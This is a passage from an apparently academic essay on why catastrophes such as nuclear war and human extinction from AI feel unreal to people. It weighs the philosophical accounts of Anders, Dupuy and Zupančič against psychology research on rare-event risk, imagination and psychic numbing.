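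Anders could reply that he wanted people to feel only as much fear as the danger deserves, and that they felt far too little. He thought calm calculation distorts judgement too. Fuchs retells Anders's story about General MacArthur, who used a computer to help decide whether the United States should intervene in Korea. The operators could enter only what they could put into numbers, so they recorded human lives and ruined countries as profits and losses.

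The story is a fair warning about what an analysis can leave out. But Anders judges the right amount of fear only by the size of the disaster, and it must also depend on how likely the disaster is. A person who has just spent a week frightening herself will struggle to estimate that likelihood well. Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, groups Anders with Karl Jaspers and Hans Morgenthau as thinkers who came to rely on "salutary fear" to shake people out of complacency, and he too questions the central role they gave it.

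The objection is weaker against Jonas. Someone can learn from fear that she cares about future generations, and estimate the odds of disaster separately. His preference for the gloomy forecast is harder to apply when there are several threats, because each has its own gloomy forecast. A ban on nuclear power might protect people from reactor accidents but leave them with a hotter climate, and they couldn't use Jonas's rule to decide which disaster to fear more.

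### Dupuy and the branching future

Dupuy, a French philosopher who draws heavily on Anders, likes to retell Anders's version of the story of Noah. Tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, Noah puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a person mourning a child or a wife may wear, and goes into the city. A crowd asks him who has died. He tells them that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." Nobody will be left to mourn them after the flood, so he is mourning them now. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and offers to help build an ark, so that the prophecy "may become false".

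The crowd has already heard the forecast many times, so Noah tells them nothing new. Dupuy takes the story to show that people can know something and be unable to believe it. He thinks defenders of the precautionary principle miss this because they assume that we fail to act on catastrophes for lack of knowledge. He also recalls the writer Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz. Levi quoted an old German adage that things that are not morally possible cannot exist.

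For his explanation, Dupuy turns to the ordinary picture of time, which he calls "occurring time". Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, reconstructs it in detail:

1. The past is fixed, and the future branches like a tree.
2. At each fork, events can go one way or another, depending partly on what people do.
3. No branch is real until events have taken it.
4. So a future catastrophe is not real yet, and there always seems to be some branch that avoids it.
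5. People who can see such a branch do not treat the catastrophe as something that is going to happen.

Dupuy's diagnosis doesn't explain why an open future would prevent belief in catastrophes but not in house fires. People also think of a house fire as one of many possible futures, and they buy insurance and smoke alarms. An open future also gives them a reason to act, because nobody would bother with an alarm if the house were going to burn down whatever they did. The most likely difference is that people have seen other people's houses burn. In that case, lack of experience would explain their disbelief in catastrophes, and their view of time would have little to do with it. Levi's adage doesn't help Dupuy either, since it concerns what people find morally unthinkable.

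### Projected time

Dupuy proposes that people think about catastrophes in a different way, which he calls "projected time". He doesn't claim that it is a truer account of time. According to Shores, he asks only that a theory of time be consistent and useful, much as the mathematician Henri Poincaré said that we may choose a geometry for its convenience. Projected time works like this:

1. People choose a point in the future and treat it as being as fixed as the past.
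2. They look back from that point to the present, as Noah does when he mourns the crowd.
3. What they do now causes that future, and what they expect of it affects what they do now. Past and future therefore form a loop.
4. There are no unused branches. An event that never happens was never possible.
5. So if a catastrophe is possible at all, it is going to happen.

Because the future point is fixed, it would stay the same even if people acted differently today. The past would have to be different instead. Shores illustrates this with his own location. He was writing in Ankara, and if he had been in New York at that moment, he couldn't have been in Ankara a second earlier. Where he is now doesn't *cause* where he was, but a different present would require a different past.

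In "enlightened doomsaying", a speaker announces a catastrophe from within projected time, presenting it as part of a fixed future in the hope that people will find it real enough to prevent.

### The prophecy that people act on

If the people believe Noah and build the ark, they do not drown, and his prediction turns out to be false. Jonah had the same problem. God sent him to tell the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, and when they repented, God spared it. Dupuy thinks Jonah first ran away from the task because he foresaw this and did not want to be a false prophet.

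In occurring time the puzzle disappears. Noah is warning of what will happen if nobody acts, and heeding the warning does not make it false. But this returns his listeners to the open future that, according to Dupuy, keeps them from believing. In projected time the puzzle is serious, because the flood cannot be both fixed and prevented. Shores notes that Dupuy sees both this contradiction and the possibility that people who thought the flood was fixed might give up.

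Shores first tries a simplified solution, in which the catastrophe will certainly come, but on no particular date, and people can keep putting it off. Dupuy similarly writes that nuclear war is bound to occur but that we may be able to postpone it for ever. But a war postponed for ever never happens, so it is hard to see in what sense it was bound to occur.

In Dupuy's full solution, the fixed point is a moment *after* the catastrophe. Suppose someone says in 2030, "By 2100 the catastrophe will necessarily have happened," without saying when. If 2100 arrives and it has not happened, the statement becomes false from then on. Dupuy holds that it was still true in 2030, because on his theory the truth of such statements depends on when people make them. This removes the formal contradiction, but most listeners would say the speaker had been wrong.

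He finds a real case in nuclear deterrence, where each side holds back because a war would destroy both. Timothy Bryar, who reviews two of Dupuy's books in *MAD Thinking*, describes two problems Dupuy sees in the usual theory. The threat to retaliate isn't credible, because a rational leader whose country was already half destroyed would gain nothing by retaliating. And deterrence that worked perfectly would undermine itself, because a war that is never going to happen is impossible in projected time, and nobody would fear an impossible war.

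Dupuy concludes that deterrence works only if it is slightly imperfect. Until events settle the matter, the future has to include both the war and its absence. The war remains part of that future because it could still start by mistake, and the chance of that can be tiny but not zero. Leaders can therefore expect to avoid war only "barring an accident".

The point about accidents does help with the first problem. A leader may doubt that her enemy would choose suicide, but she can't rule out a crisis that gets out of control. Dupuy himself reports that American and Russian strategists rely on maintaining some probability of mutual destruction.

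The second problem, though, arises only for someone who accepts projected time. On the ordinary view, a threat can work even if no one carries it out. A dog can keep a burglar away from a house for ten years without ever biting anyone. It deters him because of what *would* happen, which is the kind of unused branch that Dupuy rules out. The small chance of an accident also looks very much like a branch. Shores raises a similar doubt when he asks whether a run of failed predictions would amount to a branching record after all.

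### Would a fated catastrophe motivate anyone?

Dupuy thinks people would try harder to hold off a catastrophe if they regarded it as bound to happen. He could be right about this even if his view of time is wrong.

Death is the closest familiar case. Everyone is going to die and can only delay it, yet people take their medicine and look both ways before crossing the road. So being certain of the end doesn't paralyse people when they can still put it off, but it doesn't reliably motivate them either, since some people keep smoking.

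People's willingness to act may depend less on how certain the outcome seems than on who they think controls it. That would fit the link Billet and colleagues found between belief in divine control and weaker support for prevention, though the link is only a correlation and people can't postpone God's plan.

A belief in fate could also motivate the wrong action. A general who is sure that war is coming has a reason to strike first. Dupuy calls this "retaliation in advance" and thinks nuclear weapons have made it more likely. This is a difficulty for his own recommendation to treat nuclear war as certain.

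Dupuy says that people must coordinate around a shared picture of the future, but Shores objects that some of the most powerful people profit from the present course. Shores cites the writer Douglas Rushkoff, who met five wealthy men to discuss the future of technology. One was building an underground bunker, and the men spent an hour discussing how they would control their own guards after society collapsed. People who realise they would need the agreement of such men may lose heart.

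The bunker story raises another difficulty for Dupuy, because these men already took the catastrophe seriously enough to spend money on it, and they spent it on saving themselves.

Shores prefers a model based on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, in which several incompatible futures compete within the present and the outcome stays open. He thinks it suits people who face much stronger opponents and already feel that disaster is almost inevitable, because they need to hear that it is still undecided. He seems right about them, and Dupuy may be right about listeners who are too comfortable. Most public warnings address both groups at once, which makes either piece of advice hard to follow. Neither Shores nor Dupuy has tested his view on an audience.

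### Disavowal

Zupančič (2022) begins *Perverse Disavowal and the Rhetoric of the End* with a joke that Freud told in 1915. A man says to his wife, "If one of us dies, I'll move to Paris." Freud argued that nobody really believes in his own death, because when we try to imagine it we are still there, watching. We admit that everyone dies, but we dwell on the accident or infection that caused each death, which makes death look like bad luck instead of a necessity.

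The French psychoanalyst Octave Mannoni later summed up this attitude as "I know well, but all the same". Psychoanalysts call it disavowal and distinguish it from denial and repression. A person in denial says there is no danger, and a person who has repressed the danger cannot call it to mind. Someone who disavows the danger can describe it accurately but still behaves as if it did not exist.

According to the theory, when a person gives up a belief in words, something else has to carry it. Zupančič retells an example from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. A man whose wife had died of breast cancer could talk calmly about her last moments, but his friends noticed that he always held her pet hamster while he did so. When the hamster died, he broke down and spent a long time in hospital. Žižek calls such an object a fetish. The hamster had allowed the man to say that his wife was dead without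 fully accepting it.

Zupančič adds that knowledge itself can serve the same purpose as the hamster. People today are anxious to show that nobody has fooled them, so they announce that they know how bad things are, and the announcement lets them carry on. She changes Mannoni's formula to "I know very well, and this is why I can go on ignoring it". In the film *Don't Look Up*, a newspaper headline reports that a deadly comet is about to hit the Earth and asks whether there will be a Super Bowl. For Zupančič, the mention of the comet is like asking someone how they are before getting down to business. She thinks vivid talk of apocalypse often works the same way, as a backdrop to ordinary life.

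Zupančič's account bears most directly on the complacency claim. For Anders and Dupuy, people who talk openly about a catastrophe have at least made a start. If she is right, the talk may help keep them from acting. But she doesn't say that this effect grows with repetition or with the number of threats mentioned.

Zupančič's theory is hard to disprove, because it counts people as avoiding the danger whether they deny it or admit it and carry on. There is also a simpler explanation of the headline, which is that most readers can't do anything about a comet but can watch the football. Zupančič herself raises another difficulty, that if we never believed in our own deaths, there was nothing to disavow. She looks for an answer in Jacques Lacan's idea that death already disturbs our experience through our drives, but that idea is at least as hard to check as the theory it is meant to support.

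The hamster example does suggest a test, though. If an object protects someone from a painful belief, removing the object should make a difference. If announcing that they take a risk seriously protects people in the same way, those with no opportunity to announce it should become more troubled by the risk or do more about it.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Anders, Dupuy and Zupančič could all explain some of the same behaviour. Bellafiore notes in Compact that people at the leading AI companies warn that their machines threaten humanity and go on building them. Anders would say that they can't imagine what they are making. Dupuy could say that they see a possible future in which it all turns out well, and Zupančič could say that the warnings help them to carry on. They may also believe that somebody worse would build the machines if they stopped, or they may want the salary.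 The example can't show which of these explanations is right.

One's own death is a more useful example. It is a single death, so on Anders's account it should not be too large to feel. No branch of the future avoids it, so by Dupuy's reasoning people should believe in it. If Freud is right that they don't, both explanations are at best incomplete. Dupuy could answer that people turn death back into a branching future by treating it as an accident, as Freud describes. But then people might do the same to a catastrophe that he presents as fated, and his remedy would fail. Freud's premise is also open to question, because people write wills and buy life insurance, which they would have little reason to do if they felt immortal.

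Each account also recommends, or at least implies, a different remedy.

| Account | What should help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anders | Regular practice in imagining the outcome | People learn to picture it in detail and feel no more than before |
| Dupuy | Presenting the outcome as bound to happen, though people can delay it | People give up, or do no more than they would for a very likely outcome |
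| Zupančič | Removing the chance to acknowledge it and move on | People who acknowledge it publicly go on to do more than people who don't |

Researchers could test Anders's claim by asking some people to spend ten minutes a day imagining the consequences of a nuclear war while others read the same facts. If the first group felt more afterwards but did no more about the risk, the gap he described would be real but less important than he thought. To test Zupančič's claim, they could ask half of the participants to state publicly that they take the risk seriously, and then ask everyone for a donation. She would expect those who made the statement to give less. It is at least as plausible that they would give more, since people often try to live up to what they have said in public.

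Dupuy's claim is the hardest to test fairly. Telling people that a catastrophe is bound to happen also raises their estimate of its probability, and they might do more about it for that reason alone. A researcher would have to compare "bound to happen, though we can delay it" with something like "99% likely, though we can delay it". Dupuy should expect the first wording to have a much larger effect, because the second allows that the catastrophe might never happen. Even that result would not prove him right, since people also give certainty extra weight when they choose between ordinary gambles for money. But if both wordings had the same effect, calling the catastrophe inevitable would have added nothing beyond giving it a high probability.

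## Risks known from description and not from experience

House fires feel possible partly because people have seen other people's houses burn. If experience has this effect, people who learn about a rare event by living with it should treat it differently from people who only read about it. Psychologists have been testing this in the laboratory for more than twenty years, and their best-known result, taken alone, is evidence against the claim that the worst risks feel unreal.

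### Sampling a rare event

In a decision from description, people learn the possible outcomes and their odds from a source such as a drug leaflet. In a decision from experience, they know only what has happened to them so far. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) by offering 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The rest saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew one outcome from a gamble they knew nothing about. They could click for free as often as they liked before choosing a button to play for real money.

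One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had clicked to sample the outcomes. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The readers chose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, while the clickers chose as if it were less likely.

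Arithmetic explains much of this. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each trial, someone who observes 50 trials has a 60.5% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never seeing it, a 30.6% chance of seeing it once and an 8.9% chance of seeing it more often. If many people did this, the frequency they observed would average 1%, but about three in five would observe zero and the rest at least 2%. The students in Haifa stopped after a median of 15 clicks, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied.

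*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a vaccine that causes a seizure in two children out of 10,000. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing a seizure. A doctor who has never seen one may therefore seem surprisingly unworried to a parent who has just read about them on a website.

Later studies found a smaller gap than the one in Haifa. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and much smaller when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained when people had seen the rare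 outcome about as often as its probability predicted. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, had already argued this against critics who attributed the whole effect to sampling error.

A student who never saw the loss had no reason to think the risk existed, so she was not being careless about it.

### Why extinction should get too much weight

Like the students who read the odds, people know about extinction from descriptions rather than from sampling. On this evidence alone, we would expect them to give extinction too much weight. Hertwig and Wulff predict this for people who know a rare risk only from descriptions.

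In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, the median American estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%, which doesn't seem especially low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave a median of 1% by 2100, and experts on the various risks gave 6%. Nobody knows the right figure, so the public's estimate may be too high or too low. Still, a low estimate doesn't seem to explain why people respond weakly to the risk of extinction.

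The laboratory result may also not carry over to catastrophic risks. The students read exact odds and chose between small sums they would receive the same day. Nobody can state the odds of extinction by AI with the same authority. Hertwig and Wulff describe situations in which people have neither experience nor a valid description of the probabilities, such as that of researchers in Wuhan when reports of a new disease first came in. They call research on the gap "mute" about such cases. Extinction by AI is closer to these cases than to a gamble with stated odds, which an asteroid impact fairly closely resembles.

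### Warnings and quiet days

People also have a kind of experience with extinction, because every day of their lives has passed without it. That experience may make warnings about extinction less convincing.

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, asked volunteers to choose between two buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents, but each press had a one-in-1,000 chance of costing $15. Some volunteers read a warning about the loss before they began, while others read it after 50 rounds and were told it had been true from the start. Everyone therefore knew the same odds in the second half of the game, and in the paper's second experiment everyone had also seen the same payments from both buttons. Volunteers warned at the start pressed the risky button 53% of the time, compared with 80% for those warned after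 50 safe rounds.

In another version, the researchers held back any loss until the end of the game, so nobody could see it happen. This is about as close as a laboratory can get to a threat with no recorded losses. The difference was similar (46% against 71%). Barron and colleagues attributed most of the difference to people giving more weight to an early warning, and the rest to habit.

The order in which people learn two facts should not change their conclusions, so at least some of these volunteers were reacting to something other than the odds. The late group may not have been the one making a mistake. The risky button paid about 11.5 cents a press on average after allowing for the loss, so people who kept pressing it could expect to earn more.

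Hertwig and Wulff think a long safe record helps explain why nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to move. As a rough model, they use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another quiet day after *n* quiet days at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this rule, a woman who has lived there for 20 years should be more than 99.9% sure that tomorrow will be quiet. The same rule gives about a 95% chance that the next 365 days will all be quiet, which leaves nearly one chance in twenty of an eruption within the year. The two beliefs are consistent, but she lives through the days one at a time, and each seems to confirm that nothing is going to happen.

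Hertwig and Wulff also cite a study of 1,300 settlements and their major floods, which found that people began moving back towards the river in the second generation after a flood, even though their parents had presumably told them about it.

Quiet periods are at least some evidence that the danger from the button, the volcano or the river is small, but they are much weaker evidence about AI. If quiet years with AI reassure people anyway, that would help explain why the warnings feel unreal to them, but none of these experiments tested this. The button experiment measured what the volunteers did, and the researchers did not ask how real the $15 loss felt.

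In experiments on risky clicks, danger zones and misinformation, Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026), in *Warning*, found that warnings backfired when people would hardly have considered the risky behaviour without them. Their model also predicts that people will take a risk more often as they gain experience with it, if it seldom goes wrong. These results apply more to people who build or use a dangerous technology than to people who only hear about it, most of whom are not deciding whether to take the risk.

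### Examples, feelings and estimates

Experience also gives people examples, and they sometimes judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic in 1973. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to compare causes of death, and the participants judged accidents to be about as deadly as diseases. Diseases killed about fifteen times as many Americans, but people hear more about crashes and fires than about strokes.

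Nobody can remember a human extinction, but people can remember films about one, and they may not separate fictional examples from real ones when they judge a risk quickly. The availability heuristic therefore predicts that people will underestimate catastrophes they have never seen depicted and perhaps overestimate those that make good films.

People who use the affect heuristic judge a risk by their feelings about it instead of by examples. If they like a technology, they tend to think it has high benefits and low risks, and if they dislike it, they tend to think the reverse, although risky things are often useful. *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane and colleagues, 2000) found that this pattern became stronger when people had to answer quickly, and that telling people something favourable about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power also changed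 their judgement of its risks. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) replicated the main result with larger samples, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

Enjoying a chatbot might lead someone to judge AI to be safer than she otherwise would. But she would then have a low estimate of the risk, whereas the claim that catastrophic risks feel unreal is about people who accept a high estimate and still feel little.

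The "risk as feelings" hypothesis, which George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and two colleagues put forward in 2001, fits the claim better. They argued that people both estimate a risk and have feelings about it. The estimates depend mainly on the evidence about probability and harm, while the feelings depend more on how vivid the outcome is, how soon it might come and whether people have been through anything like it. The two can therefore conflict, and when they do, people often act on the feeling. For example, a man may be afraid of flying even though he knows the accident statistics by heart. A catastrophic risk that feels unreal would be the reverse case, in which someone judges the risk to be serious but feels little fear.

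A 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee shows how little some feelings respond to probability. People would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The thought of a shock was unpleasant enough at 1% that raising the chance to 99% added only $3.

If people dreaded extinction as they did the shock, even those who thought it very unlikely would want to do a good deal to prevent it. They generally don't, which is some evidence that they feel little dread, but only weak evidence, because they may also think that nothing they do would help, whereas paying to avoid a shock always works.

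Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, explained why global warming did not yet scare people. She argued that worry leads people to take precautions, and that recent personal experience strongly affects how they judge a risk. People who know about a danger only from scientists' projections therefore tend not to worry enough to act. She suggested simulating the effects of warming on people's home towns, though she added that worry might be necessary but not sufficient for sensible action.

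### Is distance the problem?

The future effects of warming are also far away, and many writers treat distance as the main obstacle to concern. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory, people think about distant events in more abstract terms. An event can be distant because it is far off in time or space, because its victims are unlike us, or because it is hypothetical. Extinction is hypothetical, and Fiske's respondents did describe nuclear war in mostly abstract terms.

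The evidence for the theory has not held up well. In 2015 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues pooled more than a hundred papers and found a moderate effect of distance on abstraction. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2022, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and concluded that earlier researchers had substantially overestimated the effect. The evidence is particularly weak for improbability, the kind of distance that matters most here. Sofia Calderon and colleagues (2020) twice repeated experiments in which people had described unlikely events more abstractly than likely ones. They used samples several times larger than the originals and found no effect. They advised other researchers to stop treating improbability as a form of distance until someone showed that it was one.

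Distance also explains less about climate concern than psychologists once thought. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research and found that most people already regard climate change as happening now and affecting places near them. Experiments that made it seem closer did not reliably lead people to do more about it. So a campaigner who tells people that AI could kill them within ten years, in their own town, may well be trying to correct a sense of distance that was not holding them back.

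### Imagining the outcome

When people have no experience of an outcome, imagining it might serve as a substitute. Just before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. He got a similar result when people imagined a good or bad season for a college football team, and in both cases they had received no new information about the voters or players.

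Imagining something can also affect what people do. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter had some householders hear about the benefits of cable television and others imagine enjoying them. Later, about 20% of the first group and 47% of the second subscribed. The researchers also found that people who imagined being arrested for armed robbery came to think it more likely to happen to them.

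All of these events are easy to picture. To test what happens when an event is hard to picture, Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease supposedly spreading on campus. For some students the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, muscle aches and low energy. For others they were an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation. When the symptoms were familiar, students who imagined having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it. When the symptoms were obscure, those who tried to imagine it thought they were *less* likely to catch it than those who only read about it. They seem to have taken the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that they would not catch it.

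Extinction by AI is hard to imagine, like the inflamed liver and unlike the headache. Carlsmith may have been in the same position as those students when he tried to picture nano-bots. The result also raises a problem for Anders's morning exercises in imagination, which would make the danger seem less likely if people usually failed at them. But this was a single experiment about an invented disease, and the students were judging their own chances of catching it. It is little more than a reason to test vivid messages about AI before using them, as some researchers have begun to do.

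### Two tests on nuclear war

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. They saw in detail an outcome that most of them had only heard described. Both supporters and opponents of the nuclear freeze expected the film to change public opinion.

Americans' views on arms policy changed little between polls taken just before and just after the broadcast. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, who studied viewers in more detail, thought this result understated the film's effects. In their view, the film had influenced how people pictured the aftermath of a nuclear war and how willing they said they were to help prevent one, though saying so is not the same as acting.

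Several things may explain why opinions on policy hardly moved. Most Americans already supported a freeze and did not expect to survive a nuclear war, so they learned little from the film. People who didn't watch it still read about it in the newspapers for weeks, which makes it hard to compare them with viewers. The film also did not settle what anyone should do. President Reagan, who saw it in advance, wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. A supporter of the freeze could have felt the same way and drawn the opposite conclusion about missiles.

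The second test was closer to an experiment. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, surveyed 3,000 people from an online panel, half in the UK and half in the US. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight for years and cause worldwide famine. Few participants knew much about it, and those who did mostly remembered it from the 1980s. Half of the participants answered questions about it and then looked at two graphics of its effects for a minute. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and said how they wanted their government to respond.

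| Supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Did not see the graphics | Saw the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| UK, all participants | 20.8% | 18.1% |
| US, all participants | 21.0% | 17.6% |
| UK, Conservative voters | 33.3% | 22.3% |
| US, Democratic voters | 24.6% | 15.8% |

The University of Cambridge (2023) gave these percentages when it announced the results. It described the drops as 13% in the UK and 16% in the US, which are correct as shares of the original support, but support fell by only about three percentage points in each country. Ingram said his figures were significant at the 95% level. On an ordinary two-sided test, the two countries' drops reach that level when combined, but neither does alone.

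The larger drop among Democrats also needs careful reading, because it accounts for the entire American result. Among the Americans who saw the graphics, 66 Democrats supported a nuclear strike, compared with 96 among those who did not, a difference of 30. The difference among all the Americans was at most 27, so support among non-Democrats was no lower in the group that saw the graphics. With so few supporters, the lack of a drop among non-Democrats could easily be chance.

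The poll suggests that a minute's exposure to an outcome nobody has observed can shift some people's preferences, which counts against the strongest version of the unreality claim. But we can't tell from it whether they shifted because the famine felt more real or because they had learned a relevant fact. One of the graphics summarised a study estimating that up to five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the US and Russia. Anyone who had been thinking only of blast and radiation had good reason to reconsider, with or without a picture. To separate the two explanations, Ingram would have needed a third group who read the same numbers in plain text.

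### What vividness costs

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to be true. The probability of two events both happening can't be higher than the probability of either one, but people often judge as if it could. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe and raised the estimate.

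A speaker who wants people to feel the risk from AI faces the same problem. "AI might cause human extinction" is hard to picture, so the speaker may tell a story in which a particular system designs a virus and accomplices release it in ten airports. Suppose the chance of extinction by AI is 5%, and stories like this one account for a fiftieth of that chance. Their probability is then 0.1%, but listeners gripped by the story may think it far more likely. They may also lower their estimate of the whole risk if they notice that airports could close or that the virus would mutate, and take this as an answer to the other 4.9% as well.

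## Why larger losses do not produce larger feelings

A speaker who distrusts vivid stories can instead say that extinction would kill about eight billion people, however it happened. Anders expected people to feel little in response to such numbers, because he thought the human capacity for feeling is limited. Psychologists have since tested ideas close to his, but they have given similar names to quite different findings.

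### Four kinds of insensitivity

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bomb and described their "psychic numbing" in *Death in Life* (1967). They told him they had very quickly "ceased to feel". Shutting off feeling let them keep going among the dead and dying, as it did for rescue workers. Lifton was describing people who had been there, so his account is weak evidence about people who only read a death toll. Writers on nuclear weapons, Lifton among them, later stretched the term to cover people who only live under the threat of war.

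In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues used "psychophysical numbing" for an effect that has more to do with perception than emotion. They proposed that concern rises with the number of lives at stake, but each additional life adds less than the one before, much as a match looks bright in a dark room and almost disappears in sunlight.

In compassion fade, total concern falls as the number of victims grows, so people care less about eight sick children than about one. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes this decline from concern that only levels off. In scope neglect, the response hardly depends on the number. These effects all concern the size of a loss, unlike habituation, which comes from repetition.

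| | One death | A million deaths | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychic numbing | Most witnesses grieve normally | Witnesses shut down | Witnesses shut down, while there are any |
| Psychophysical numbing | Strong concern | More concern, but nothing like a million times as much | The most concern, but only somewhat more than for half of humanity |
| Compassion fade | The most concern | Much less | Less still |
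| Scope neglect | Some concern | About the same | About the same |

### Three curves

In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) plotted several ways concern might change with the number of lives at risk. If every life has equal value, concern should rise in a straight line. Under psychophysical numbing, it rises steeply at first and then flattens. Slovic thought even this was too optimistic to explain why the world ignores genocide, so he added a curve in which concern peaks at one life, starts to fall at two and eventually collapses.

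The table below shows total concern on each curve, with concern for one death set at 1. The concave column raises the number of deaths to the power 0.32, an exponent that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues took from an earlier study in which people judged the size of various wars. Slovic gave no formula for the collapsing curve, so the last column uses the power −0.32 only as an illustration.

| Deaths | Straight line | Concave | Collapsing |
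|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 83 | 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 1,476 | 0.0007 |

On the concave curve, extinction arouses about 18 times as much concern as a million deaths, although it would kill 8,000 times as many people. Extinction would still disturb people more than any other event. It would disturb them less than the death of one stranger only if the collapsing curve were right. So psychophysical numbing, like Anders's limit on feeling, doesn't explain why extinction would feel unreal.

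The exponent of 0.32 depends on how the deaths are presented. When the researchers described the same wars by deaths per day instead of deaths per war, it rose to 0.99, making the relationship almost linear.

### The refugee camps

In the summer of 1994 cholera was spreading among Rwandans who had fled to Zaire. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials in a small country, choosing between programmes that cost about the same. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 refugees by providing clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a plan for roads and a plan for jobs, but not directly with each other, on a scale from −6 to +6. The programme for the small camp scored an average of +0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20.

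Few students seem to have based their answers on the risk of riots or reinfection in a large, desperate camp. When the researchers asked for reasons, only one student mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, some of them as a reason to help the *larger* camp.

In a second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. In a small camp, the plane would raise the share of water needs met from 5% to 50%, or from 50% to 95%. In a large camp, it would raise the share by only two percentage points. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and agreed to send the plane 93% of the time. For large camps, the figures were 4.54 and 59%. The researchers excluded the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

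In a third study, researchers asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. 65% said it would have to save more lives when the disease was more common. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same answer for every disease, and their median was 100. When the researchers then set three treatments side by side and stated how many lives each would save, most students gave the top rank to the one that would save the most.

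Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies in five samples totaling 4,799 people. They got the same result with the water planes both times. The study with the roads and jobs gave the opposite of the original result all three times, with participants preferring to save 4,500 people in the larger camp.

This may be because participants could read off the percentages in the plane study but not in the other one, and percentages seem to evoke a good deal of feeling. Slovic describes an experiment in which students supported an airport-safety measure more strongly if it would save 98% of 150 lives than if it would save 150 lives. Even saving 85% of the 150 got more support than saving all of them. People can easily tell that 98% is nearly everything, even when they find it hard to say whether 150 lives is a lot.

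If people judge a measure by the percentage of those at risk it would save, they should value one certain to prevent extinction, since it would save 100%. Real measures only make extinction less likely. One that cut the chance from 10% to 9.9% would save eight million lives on average, but it would seem negligible because that is only 0.1% of those at risk.

### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known example of scope neglect is a survey from the early 1990s, in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that people in all three groups had pictured much the same thing, a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil,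 and had chosen an amount based on how they felt about that image.

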